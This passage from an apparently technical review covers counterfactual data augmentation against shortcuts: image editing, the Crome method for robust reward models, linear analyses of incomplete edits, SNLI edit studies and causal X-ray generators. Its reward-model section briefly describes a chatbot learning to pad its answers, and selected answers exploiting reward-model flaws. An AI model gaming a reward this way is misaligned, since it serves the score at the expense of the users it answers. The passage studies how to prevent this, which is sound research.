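| ControlNet | 74.5% | 65.4% | 71.5% | 30.0% |
| SDEdit | 76.4% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 31.9% |
| Text-only generation | 83.7% | 67.6% | 71.5% | 40.8% |
| Retrieval | 82.9% | 70.1% | 70.4% | 31.1% |

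Text-only generation did better than every editing method on three datasets and tied with ControlNet on the fourth. Starting from the original picture often hurt the results, because an edited photograph may still look too much like a photograph to pass for a sketch.

The prompts usually named the style of the test pictures, information the older methods could not use. When Yuan and colleagues left out the test style when generating the PACS images, SDEdit's average fell only from 76.4% to 76.0%. However, Stable Diffusion had probably seen many pictures in all these styles during training, and the retrieval results suggest that access to those pictures explains much of the gain. On Office-Home, real pictures from Stable Diffusion's training data were more useful than generated ones. Retrieval is also faster once the search system is running, but it needs more than 200 terabytes of storage,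 compared with about 8 gigabytes for the generator.

The wording of the prompts made little difference overall. Short templates, handwritten descriptions and prompts written by a language model all gave average accuracies between 60.8% and 61.2% with SDEdit. The language model's more detailed prompts helped on NICO++, where the names of the settings are vague. Discarding generated images that matched their prompts poorly did not help consistently.

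The second set of experiments tested three specific shortcuts. ImageNet-9 measures reliance on backgrounds, as it did in the experiments on pasted objects and on the counterfactual generative network. The second test uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The third uses CelebA portraits in which hair colour and gender are correlated in the training set and the correlation is reversed in the test set. The table gives results for ResNet-18, a smaller classifier, and includes PixMix, an older method that mixes pictures with abstract patterns such as fractals.

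| Training data | Accuracy on random backgrounds | Background gap | Accuracy with conflicting texture | Accuracy with reversed hair correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 73.5% | 12.5 points | 18.8% | 77.2% |
| PixMix | 79.8% | 12.2 points | 26.9% | 76.6% |
| SDEdit | 73.3% | 9.6 points | 31.5% | 86.6% |
| ControlNet | 75.2% | 10.5 points | 21.9% | 89.3% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 78.9% | 9.3 points | 26.2% | 86.9% |
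| Text-only generation | 69.6% | 6.2 points | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| Retrieval | 73.8% | 6.3 points | 33.9% | 77.9% |

Yuan and colleagues rank the methods by gaps and similar measures of bias, and on that basis recommend text-only generation for removing shortcuts. The accuracies support this recommendation for texture and hair colour, but not for backgrounds. Text-only generation halved the background gap, but accuracy fell by 3.9 points on random backgrounds and by about 10 on matching ones. For a classifier that must work in unfamiliar places, InstructPix2Pix would be a better choice, as would PixMix, which needs no generator.

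For hair colour, retrieval hardly improved on the original pictures, while all four generation methods gained at least 9 points. Generation has an advantage here because a generator can be prompted for combinations that are rare on the web. ControlNet did well because keeping the edges preserves a face while its hair changes colour.

Simple augmentation also works better for simple changes. On small images with added blur, noise or compression, PixMix averaged 78.6%, compared with 75.1% for SDEdit and 73.6% without augmentation. The ranking of the editing methods could now be different, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022 and newer image editors follow instructions more closely.

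### Training reward models to ignore length and style

Shortcuts do extra harm in a reward model because another model learns from its scores. Suppose people usually preferred the longer of two answers because it was also more complete. The reward model may learn to reward length itself, and a chatbot trained with it will then learn to pad its answers.

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same question. If the first answer's score is higher than the second's by *d*, the model's probability that people prefer the first is

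*σ*(*d*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*d*))

This is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when *d* is 2.

Robust Reward Model training (RRM), which Liu and others introduced in 2024, adds comparisons that include answers to unrelated questions. An answer about poaching eggs should not win points for its formatting when the question is about thunder. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls this kind of augmentation coarse, since it does not isolate the individual qualities that make an answer good. Its own method, Crome, builds more specific pairs:

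1. A language model lists the qualities that should determine the score, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an existing answer to be better or worse on one of these qualities. The better version is labelled as the winner.
3. The program takes the same two answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them as a tie. It does this with pairs from the original data as well.
4. An ordinary reward model scores all the new pairs, and the program keeps those that it gets wrong or is unsure about.

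An invented example shows why the third step is useful. The question is why we see lightning before we hear thunder. Answer A explains that light travels faster than sound and that the delay is about three seconds per kilometre. Answer B, a less complete rewrite, says only that light travels faster than sound. A should win, but it is also longer, so this pair alone could reinforce a preference for length.

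Now attach both answers to the question "How do I poach an egg?" Neither is any use, so the correct label is a tie. A reward model that likes length would still score A higher. For ties, the training loss is

−½[log *σ*(*d*) + log *σ*(−*d*)]

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when A leads by 2. Training therefore reduces the reward for length without anyone having to identify length as the problem. The model can still prefer A for the thunder question, because there the extra detail is relevant.

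The tie label may sometimes be wrong. If one answer gives dangerous instructions and the other declines to, the refusal is arguably better whatever the question was. Any such errors do not seem to have hurt Crome much, since it improved most on safety.

The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the edits and trained several reward models. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. These results are for a model that compares two answers directly and is based on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google.

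| Training | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Across six combinations of base model and training method, Crome's average score was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's. Crome scored higher on safety and reasoning in all six, but RRM scored higher on difficult chat questions in three.

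A second benchmark, reWordBench, changes the wording or adds irrelevant text or code without changing which answer is better. Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 such changes. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with a 21.5% drop for RRM. Its lead on the altered answers therefore comes mostly from higher accuracy in general and only slightly from greater resistance to the alterations.

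Some of the improvement could also come from Gemini's knowledge, which the edits pass on to a smaller model. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini with Gemma 3 27B, an open model. Crome then averaged 85.2% on RewardBench, which is still above RRM's 82.5% but 2.7 points lower than with Gemini, so the quality of the editor evidently matters. The test cannot rule out that knowledge was transferred, because Gemma 3 27B is also larger and newer than the model trained on its edits.

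Every version trained with tie pairs did better than one trained only on improved and degraded answers. Ties made with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style.

Crome's theoretical argument covers less than these experiments do. In a simplified model, the error in the learned scores depends mainly on the number of relevant qualities and grows only slowly with the number of irrelevant ones. But the proof assumes that changing a relevant quality does not change the irrelevant ones, whereas in the thunder example, making the answer less complete also made it shorter.

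The researchers also used the reward models to choose the best of several answers by a chatbot. With 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to RRM's in 45.5% of cases and RRM's in 22.0%, and judged the rest to be ties. With 4 answers, the figures were 28.0% and 14.1%. A larger selection is more likely to include an answer that scores well because of a flaw in the reward model, so it is encouraging that Crome's lead grew. Training a chatbot on the scores would be a harder test, because the chatbot could learn to produce such answers.

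## When edited samples remove a shortcut and when they create one

Label-flipping edits by crowd workers made sentiment classifiers more accurate on product reviews and tweets, but the same editing procedure brought no such gain for sentence pairs. This is probably because a classifier trained on the edits learns to ignore any causal attribute the editor left unchanged, along with the shortcuts.

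### One causal and one non-causal attribute

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He) analyzes this in a linear model. The label *y* is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the simplest case, a causal attribute *c* and a non-causal attribute *n* each equal *y* plus independent noise of variance 1. For a film review, *c* might measure how approving the adjectives are, and *n* how much romance the film contains. In other data, *n* may be related to the label differently or not at all.

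A least-squares classifier predicts *y* as *w₁c* + *w₂n*. Each attribute has a variance of 2 (1 from the label and 1 from the noise). Its covariance with the label is 1, and so is its covariance with the other attribute. The best weights therefore satisfy

2*w₁* + *w₂* = 1

*w₁* + 2*w₂* = 1

which makes both of them 1/3. The classifier gives romance as much weight as approval because nothing in the training data distinguishes the two.

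We now add an edited copy of every example. The ideal edit flips the label and moves *c* by 2 towards the other class, the distance that makes the new label most likely. The editor leaves *n* alone and doesn't need to know that it is the shortcut. A positive review with *c* = 1.3 and *n* = 0.8 becomes a negative one with *c* = −0.7 and *n* = 0.8. The product of *n* and the label averages 1 in the originals and −1 in the copies, because the label changed but *n* did not. Over the whole set, the covariance between *n* and the label is therefore zero, and so is the covariance between *n* and *c*. The equations reduce to 2*w₁* = 1 and 2*w₂* = 0, so the weights are 1/2 and 0, and the shortcut is gone.

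### Editing only some of the causal attributes

Most texts have more than one causal attribute. Suppose reviewers express their opinions through adjectives (*c₁*) and sarcasm (*c₂*), and editors change only the adjectives. Sarcasm then appears equally often with both labels, just as romance does, and least squares gives it a weight of zero too.

The damage depends on how much of the causal signal the editors change. Let *c₁* be √*a* × *y* plus noise and *c₂* be √(1 − *a*) × *y* plus noise, so that *a* is the edited attribute's share of the squared signal. The table shows the weights when *a* is 0.25. The last two columns are for test data in which *n* is pure noise. "Error" is the average squared difference between the classifier's output and that of the ideal classifier, which uses both causal attributes and ignores *n*.

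| Training data | Weight of *c₁* | Weight of *c₂* | Weight of *n* | Error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 76% |
| Originals and complete edits | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| Originals and edits to *c₁* only | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 69% |

Without edits, the error is 1/6 whatever the value of *a*. With incomplete edits, it is

(1 − *a*)/(2(1 + *a*))

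which exceeds 1/6 whenever *a* is below 0.5. Editing a minority of the causal signal is therefore worse than not editing at all, at least on this test.

Joshi and He state a higher threshold, about 0.767, in their Proposition 1. They use the same conventions: unlimited data, noise of variance 1, causal and non-causal signals each with a squared length of 1, and a test in which *n* is noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their threshold differs because the error formula in their appendix omits the product of *c₁* and *c₂*. This product does not average to zero, since both causal attributes follow the label in the test data. Restoring the term gives the expression above and a threshold of 0.5. Measuring accuracy gives the same threshold, since the signal is √*a* times as large as the noise after incomplete edits and √0.5 times as large without edits.

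The threshold also depends on how the shortcut fails. If *n* points to the wrong label in the test data, for example because every romance is bad, the original classifier's causal and non-causal signals cancel out and it does no better than guessing. The classifier trained with incomplete edits ignores *n* and still gets 69% right. This may explain why classifiers trained on edited data do so well on edited test sets, where the untouched attributes go with the opposite label, and much less well on ordinary data from another source, where the old shortcuts are often just less reliable.

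### Training on one type of edit at a time

Joshi and He then looked for the same effect in real edits. For example, the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is true given its premise. One editor makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking", another by changing "two" to "three". A classifier trained only on edits like the first could learn to rely on verbs and ignore numbers.

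They sorted the crowd workers' edits to SNLI sentence pairs into six types:

- *negation*, such as adding "not"
- *quantifier*, such as changing "many" to "three"
- *word swap*, which replaces a few words with others of the same grammatical kind
- *phrase replacement*, which replaces a short phrase and leaves the rest of the sentence's structure alone
- *insertion*
- *deletion*.

Three types of edit were common enough to train on. For each, RoBERTa was trained on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of that type. The baseline was trained on a similar number of unedited SNLI pairs. The table gives accuracy on test pairs of each type, averaged over five runs.

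| Training data | Word swap | Insertion | Phrase replacement | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Models trained on the edited sets did worse than the baseline in 11 of 15 comparisons when tested on types of edit missing from their training data. Training on word swaps lowered accuracy on all five other types. Training on phrase replacements worked better, probably because that category is broad and overlaps with the others.

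The largest loss, from 69.3% to 55.0% on negation, is less certain than it looks because the test has only 80 items, so 14 points amount to about 11 answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different samples of training data, the gap was 9 points (66.8% against 57.8%).

The gap on negation disappeared with a larger training set of 7,000 examples, 10% of them edits. The baseline and the insertion-trained model both scored 77.3%. Across all edit types, the insertion-trained model scored slightly higher, at 72.9% against 71.4%. The unedited pairs contain many kinds of causal attributes, which apparently stops the classifier from discarding the ones that the edits don't change.

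Results for yes/no questions fit this explanation. The researchers replaced 683 of 9,427 ordinary training examples with edits of one type, because training on edits alone gave results no better than guessing. Models trained on these mixed sets beat the baseline in 10 of 12 comparisons on unseen types of edit. For example, training on word swaps raised accuracy on phrase replacements from 69.0% to 80.8%. Incomplete edits can therefore help with other types of edit, even though the linear model gives every unedited attribute a weight of zero.

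### Edited pairs against new pairs

A training set that combines all the crowd workers' edits covers more causal attributes than one with a single type of edit. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether it covers enough by comparing three training sets: the 1,700 original SNLI pairs given to the workers, those pairs plus the workers' edits (8,300 pairs in total), and 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs. They drew five samples of the unedited pairs and trained RoBERTa 20 times in each round with varying settings.

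They tested the models on about 20,000 pairs from MNLI, which takes its text from ten sources, unlike SNLI, whose premises all describe photographs. The median model trained on edited data did better than the one trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than the one trained on as many unedited pairs. Most tests of specific reasoning skills gave the same result.

The edits also added less variety than new pairs did, as measured by the number of distinct words and word sequences in each set.

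| Training set | Pairs | Different words | Different four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 1,700 | 3,500 | 21,500 |
| Originals and edits | 8,300 | 4,800 | 42,500 |
| Unedited pairs | 8,300 | 6,200 | 60,200 |

Five versions of one sentence pair share most of their words, so the edited set has only about 70% as many four-word sequences as the unedited one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the improvement over the 1,700 originals may come only from the greater variety of a larger dataset. They see no obvious value in collecting edits for training if an edit takes a worker as long as a new example. But edited yes/no questions were worth collecting when they cost much less than new ones.

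Joshi and He later found that whether edited data works better than unedited data depends on the dataset's size and the model. On MNLI, edited pairs were better only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples in total. Beyond that, accuracy levelled off with edited data but kept improving with unedited data. BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% without, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on much more text, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. A stronger pretrained model can probably learn from the few examples in ordinary data that contradict a shortcut, so it gains less from extra ones.

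In another experiment, the training set stayed at 1,400 examples while the number of edit types in it increased. Accuracy on MNLI rose with each added type and exceeded the baseline once all the types were included. This supports the idea that the variety of edits matters more than the number of examples. But the series began with insertions alone, which had transferred worst, so some of the rise may have come from replacing insertions with more useful edits.

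### How editing creates a shortcut

Incomplete edits can make a classifier ignore a useful attribute. Editors can also make a useless attribute more predictive of a label if they use the same words whenever they edit a sample to have that label.

In an invented example, a dataset has 100 entailments and 100 contradictions, and "not" appears in 10 hypotheses of each kind, so the word does not help predict the label. Editors turn every entailment into a contradiction and insert "not" in 60 hypotheses that lacked it. They turn every contradiction into an entailment by changing other words. In the combined set, "not" appears in 80 contradictions and 20 entailments. When "not" is present, a classifier can now predict the label with 80% accuracy without using the premise.

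The SNLI edits had a similar effect. Joshi and He found that contradiction was already the most common label for hypotheses with a negation word, and that the edits increased its share. They then tested models on pairs where negation is misleading. On MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on the same amount of unedited data. On an artificial test that adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, accuracy was 49.6% with edited data and 57.5% with unedited data. Huang and colleagues had already found on this artificial test that a model trained on 1,700 originals plus thousands of edits did worse than even a model trained on the originals alone.

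The edits also strengthened a shortcut based on shared words. When more than 90% of the words in a hypothesis also appear in the premise, the correct label is usually entailment, and it was entailment even more often in the edited data. This may be because copying words from the premise is an easy way to make a hypothesis true. The effect on accuracy is hard to measure because models trained with and without the edits both recognised fewer than 10% of the non-entailments in HANS.

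Editing the wrong words can also create a shortcut. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) gives the example of a beer review with a label for smell: "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." Suppose a program flips the label to negative but rewrites the sentence about taste instead of the one about smell. The sentence about smell, which should determine the label, now appears with both labels. The sentence about taste matches the label each time, so it becomes a shortcut.

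### Checking the balance of each word

Dataset builders can look for such shortcuts before training. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test for each word. If a word appears *n* times, and a share *p* of those appearances has a particular label, the test computes

*z* = (*p* − *p₀*)/√(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*)/*n*)

where *p₀* is the share expected by chance. In the invented example, *p* is 0.8, *p₀* is 0.5 and *n* is 100, which gives a *z* of 6. Chance alone would almost never produce a value that high. The formula takes account of frequency, so it can also detect weaker associations in common words. In SNLI, it picked out words as ordinary as "for" and "to".

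The test uses a stricter definition of "spurious" than film-review editing does. Gardner and colleagues hold that no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task, not even "amazing" in a review, because a word's meaning depends on context. An editor who replaces "amazing" with "awful" treats the word as causal. A *z* score can therefore identify words to examine, but it cannot show which of them are non-causal.

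They also derived a rule that edits should change the label about half the time. Suppose 100 reviews contain "romance", 90 of them positive, and the editors never touch the word. If they flip every label, only 10 of the edited reviews are positive. If they flip half of the labels at random, 45 positive reviews stay positive and 5 negative ones become positive, so the word appears equally often with each label.

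But this applies only when the edited reviews are used without the originals. If the originals stay in the training set, flipping every label gives 100 positive reviews out of 200, which is balanced, while flipping half gives 140. The rule and the linear model lead to different edits because they apply to different training sets.

When researchers edited yes/no questions, the label changed about 43% of the time for the median word, and almost all the significant associations disappeared. In film reviews, where every edit changed the label, the edited texts showed about as many associations as the originals. Both results fit the rule, but its proof assumes that the choice of words to edit is independent of whether the label changes. Gardner and colleagues accept that no human editor works this way. An editor who adds "not" to get a contradiction breaks the assumption, and no overall rate of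 label changes can correct for that.

### Evidence that people edit causal words

These results don't show that people edit the wrong words. Kaushik and colleagues took the random-word test they had run on film reviews and repeated it on SNLI, using words that people had highlighted as the reason for the label. The table shows BERT's accuracy with only two labels, entailment and contradiction, so guessing gives about 50%.

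| Test data | Intact training text | Highlighted words replaced | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.6% | 71.9% | 85.4% |
| SNLI with edited premises | 72.7% | 51.4% | 70.4% |
| SNLI with edited hypotheses | 84.7% | 53.2% | 79.2% |
| MNLI, first five sources | 75.6% | 53.3% | 70.8% |
| MNLI, other five sources | 77.9% | 52.5% | 72.8% |

Replacing the highlighted words reduced accuracy outside SNLI almost to chance. But the researchers point out that the comparison is not quite fair. They used only pairs with at least 10 highlighted words, and many of these pairs have most of their words highlighted, so the two treatments replaced different amounts of text.

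Highlighting also worked for film reviews. In a different set of reviews, replacing all the highlighted words lowered the Yelp accuracy of Longformer, a language model for long texts, by 26.4 points, while replacing the other words raised it by 3.9 points. Highlighting takes less work than rewriting, but edited texts can go straight into the training set, and it is less clear how to train a large pretrained model on highlights.

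Kaushik and colleagues' linear model also has an anticausal version, in which the writer's opinion determines the words, as in Joshi and He's model. In this version, the non-causal attribute gets some weight even with perfect measurement, unlike in the causal version. If every coefficient and noise variance in their anticausal formulas is 1, the causal attribute gets a weight of 0.625 and the non-causal one 0.125. Adding measurement error of variance 1 to the causal attribute changes these weights to about 0.45 and 0.18. Here too, the edits reduce the non-causal attribute's weight to zero.

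However, both versions have only one causal attribute, so neither can represent an editor who changes only part of the causal signal. The experiments are similarly limited, since they show that the words people choose are important without ruling out that the others are too. BERT scored about 5 points lower on MNLI when the other words were replaced with random words, which suggests that they contained useful information, although random words also make a sentence harder to understand.

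The positive and negative results are therefore compatible. Joshi and He describe their analysis as a complement to the earlier one, since people do edit causal words but not enough different ones. This could also explain why edited data helps sentiment classification more than inference. A review usually expresses its opinion many times in similar language, so a few thousand edits may cover most of the signal. A hypothesis can be false because of a verb, a number, a place or a missing "not", and editors who always pick the easiest change will cover only some of these. Dataset size explains much of the remaining disagreement, because Huang and colleagues used 8,300 pairs, well above the size at which unedited data performed as well as edited data.

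### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Language models have made edits cheap enough to collect in large numbers, so the choice of edits now matters more than their price. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* describes edits that target specific label-predicting phrases. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini edits only the premise, so the phrase stays in the hypothesis while the label changes. Two language models must both approve each edit.

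The study compared two ways of training ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, on 14,631 edits and their originals. "Consistency" is the share of pairs in which the model gets both the original and the edit right.

| Training | Ordinary SNLI pairs | Original and edited pairs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then edits and their originals | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
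| The same, mixed with other SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Training only on the edits and their originals lowered the score on ordinary pairs by 5.3 points, and the drop grew with the number of edits. Adding an equal number of random SNLI pairs, redrawn for each pass through the data, recovered most of the drop without reducing consistency. Joshi and He had seen the same benefit from keeping plenty of ordinary data in their larger training sets.

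However, the same program generated the training and test edits, and the study did not test the model on another dataset such as MNLI. The results show that the model stopped relying on the targeted phrases, but not that it became better at inference in general.

The balancing is also incomplete, because the task has three labels and the program turns contradictions only into entailments. "Nobody is", which always had the contradiction label in SNLI, now appears equally often with two labels but still never with neutral. An edited premise never appears in a neutral pair, so any visible trace of editing would be a new clue. The crowd workers who edited SNLI avoided this problem by writing a version for each of the other labels.

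Lack of variety is still a problem in newer generators. Ibrahim and colleagues found that when only 1% of their medical images had labels, counterfactual images looked better than newly sampled ones but were less varied. The sampled images produced better classifiers in that setting. For text, one way to diversify edits is to retrieve real sentences. *CoBA* (2025) replaces the small label-flipping edit with a newly written text. It breaks the original into simple statements of subject, relation and object, changes some of them to counter several biases at once, and has a language model write the new text from the result.

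Writing counterfactuals in several languages also adds variety. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that adding multilingual counterfactuals worked better than adding English ones alone, especially for Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Some of this gain may come from having more training text in those languages.

Poor edits can still lower accuracy. *Macro* (2026) added machine-written counterfactuals to the training data for two multilingual classification tasks. Its own edits improved accuracy on both, while those from a competing method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. Accuracy was measured on ordinary test sets, where training on the original data had already achieved most of the possible improvement, so the experiment provides little evidence about robustness to shortcuts.

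An edit can also be incomplete within a single sentence. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, describe a program that changed "The trackpad is nice and smooth" to "The trackpad is poor and smooth". If the new sentence goes into the training set as negative, the classifier learns to discount "smooth", even though it is a valid sign of a positive opinion about a trackpad. Their method checks that the opinion of the chosen feature has reversed, that opinions of other features have not, and that the sentence does not contradict itself. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) uses a separate reasoning model for a similar check, accepting an edited answer only if that model gives the same verdict when the original and edited answers are swapped.

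These checks catch bad edits, but they cannot detect when many valid edits all change the same kind of word. Much of the evidence on this problem comes from small classifiers, and *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that few researchers have studied counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning large language models.

One alternative leaves training unchanged. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* edits each input when the model is in use, setting the shortcut to different values, and takes a weighted average of the model's answers. Because the model does not change, it cannot unlearn a causal attribute. The best version performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on balanced data. However, the correct weights depend on the training data, and finding them without that data requires further assumptions. The method also requires knowing what the shortcut is.

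## What a causal graph adds

A causal graph becomes relevant when the edited attribute affects other attributes, because a realistic edit must then change those too. For example, an edit that removes an effusion compressing the lungs should also show the lungs expanded. Changing one attribute while holding the rest fixed requires no graph. Realistic edits may not produce better classifiers, and few experiments have tested whether they do.

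Researchers have mostly tested the two families on different data, using film reviews, sentence pairs and pasted backgrounds for hand-crafted edits, and digits, faces and medical scans for causal generative models. Chang and colleagues used ImageNet-9, as did Sauer and Geiger, but their results are hard to compare because, before any augmentation, Chang and colleagues' classifier scored 47.5% on mismatched backgrounds and Sauer and Geiger's scored 78.9%. Claims that both families are competitive, such as Zhou, Wu and Ng's, therefore seldom rest on direct comparison.

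### One generator design with three kinds of conditioning

The closest thing to a direct test is a September 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues. They trained the same type of generator, a hierarchical autoencoder, with deterministic, undirected and causal conditioning. They did not include edits made by people, but deterministic conditioning follows the same principle as a pasted background.

In one causal graph for chest X-rays, age affects pleural effusion, and both affect lung volume. If a user removes the effusion from a 75-year-old patient's X-ray, deterministic conditioning changes neither the age nor the lung volume. Undirected conditioning expands the lungs but probably also makes the patient younger, while causal conditioning expands the lungs and keeps the age at 75.

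Undirected conditioning requires knowing which variables are related, and causal conditioning also requires knowing the direction of each relationship. In the program, a small reversible network represents each arrow of the graph. The undirected version adds networks that run in the opposite direction, and the deterministic version has none.

Each generator can produce training images in two ways. In *editing*, it encodes a real X-ray, predicts any variables missing from its record, changes one variable, updates the others and decodes the result. In *sampling*, it draws the image code at random, chooses a value for one variable, draws the others in turn and decodes the result into an entirely synthetic X-ray.

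### Coloured digits with a correct and a reversed graph

Ibrahim and colleagues first used handwritten digits, for which they could write the true causal rules. They made four datasets with different graphs and trained all three kinds of generator on each. In one dataset, the digit affects the background colour, and both affect the digit's colour.

The scores below are log-likelihoods, which measure how well the new image fits the true rules. Higher is better, and a difference of 2.3 means that one result is about ten times as probable as the other under those rules.

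| Attribute changed | Attribute measured | Should it respond? | Deterministic | Undirected | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Background colour | Yes | −2.65 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| Digit | Digit's colour | Yes | −2.73 | −0.65 | −0.67 |
| Background colour | Digit's colour | Yes | −2.61 | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Digit's colour | Background colour | No | −0.84 | −2.63 | −0.83 |

Deterministic conditioning failed when the edited attribute had effects, and undirected conditioning failed when that attribute had causes. Causal conditioning did about as well as the better of the other two in every row. The pattern was the same for the other three graphs.

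In this dataset, the thickness of a digit affects its brightness, and brightness affects its colour. To test a wrong graph, the researchers reversed these arrows in the causal generator and kept the data the same. The causal generator then did only as well as the worse of the other two on each measurement. When a user changes the thickness, a model with reversed arrows treats brightness as a cause of thickness and leaves it unchanged, which is the deterministic error. When a user changes the colour, the model also changes the brightness and thickness, which is the undirected error.

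A better fit to the data would not have exposed this mistake. Reversing every arrow in a graph like this one leaves its statistical independences unchanged, so flexible networks can fit the data equally well in either direction. Whoever draws the graph must know the direction from another source or make assumptions about the form of the mechanisms. Reversing every arrow is an extreme case, and a single wrong arrow would presumably spoil only the edits that depend on it. Still, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest deterministic or undirected conditioning for anyone unsure of the graph.

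### Chest X-rays with a link between sex and disease

For the medical test, the researchers used about 187,000 images from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They could not verify the graph this time. Patients with an effusion were older on average (63.1 years, against 58.7), and the researchers cite clinical evidence that age is a cause, but they describe the arrow from age to effusion as an assumption.

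The training images were selected to create a spurious correlation between sex and effusion. At a bias level of 0.9, 90% of the men were healthy and 10% had an effusion, with the proportions reversed for women. Each generator was trained on these biased images and then produced one new image for every real one, with the opposite proportions. A classifier was trained on the real and generated images together to detect effusions, then tested on X-rays without the added bias.

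They also hid some of the labels, leaving as few as 1%. The table gives the AUC as a percentage. The first five rows average the results for bias levels of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95.

| Share of data labelled | No added images | Edited, deterministic | Edited, undirected | Edited, causal | Sampled, deterministic | Sampled, undirected | Sampled, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.2 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.4 |
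| 20% | 81.7 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 85.6 |
| 10% | 80.4 | 81.2 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 81.9 | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| 5% | 78.0 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 82.4 |
| 1% | 75.4 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| All settings | 78.9 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 81.7 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 82.3 |

Using the relationships between variables added 1.5 to 2 points on average. Knowing the direction of those relationships added at most another 0.2 points, a gain too small by itself to justify the extra assumptions.

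The graph's advantage nearly disappeared when all the data had labels, which suggests that much of the gain came from filling in missing information. The undirected and causal generators can infer a missing lung volume partly from the patient's age and diagnosis, while the deterministic one can use only the image. The graph could do little about the spurious correlation itself, because it has no arrows to or from sex. All three generators can therefore change the diagnosis while keeping the patient's sex fixed.

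The last row also includes a test with full labels in which every man was healthy and every woman had an effusion. The AUC was 50.3 without augmentation, where 50 is chance, and between 51 and 53 with each of the six kinds of generated image. The generators' training data contained no healthy women, so they could not learn to distinguish the features of the disease from those of the patient's sex. The graph specifies that an effusion affects the lungs, but not what an effusion looks like. Counterfactual generative networks could handle perfectly correlated colours because their design separates shape from colour in advance.

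Even correct conditioning doesn't guarantee a correct image. Changing only the lung volume also flipped the apparent diagnosis in about 31% of the causal generator's images and 32% of the deterministic generator's, although both should have preserved it. With undirected conditioning, which permits the diagnosis to change, it flipped in 56%.

### Realistic edits and varied samples

Edited images usually looked more realistic than sampled ones, since each edit starts from a real X-ray. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures realism by comparing the distribution of generated images with that of real ones, and a lower FID means the two are more alike. With 1% of the data labelled, the causal generator's FID was 1.73 for edits and 3.31 for samples. The difference was much smaller for undirected conditioning (2.22 for edits and 2.29 for samples).

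An edit can only vary an existing image, and when few images have labels, the edited images resemble one another. The researchers converted each generated image into a list of numbers and measured how widely the images were spread, how many had no close neighbour and how evenly they filled a set of clusters. Sampled images were more varied than edited ones on these measures, especially when there were few labels.

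This affected the classifiers. Averaged over the three kinds of conditioning, those trained with edits scored about 0.4 points higher when all the data had labels, while those trained with samples scored 2 points higher when only 1% did. More realism therefore seems to help little once the images are good enough, and variety seems to help more when labelled data is scarce. The crowd workers' sentence edits were also limited in variety.

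### How undirected edits strengthen the link with age

The direction of the arrows made a clearer difference to fairness between age groups. To remove the link between sex and disease, the program sets the diagnosis of each generated patient. The undirected generator then draws an age to match the diagnosis, so healthy patients tend to be young and patients with an effusion tend to be old, which strengthens the correlation between age and disease.

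Ibrahim and colleagues measured the consequences on X-rays from another source, MIMIC, using generators trained with 10% of the labels. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest AUC among five age groups. Without added images, the gap was 8.7 points.

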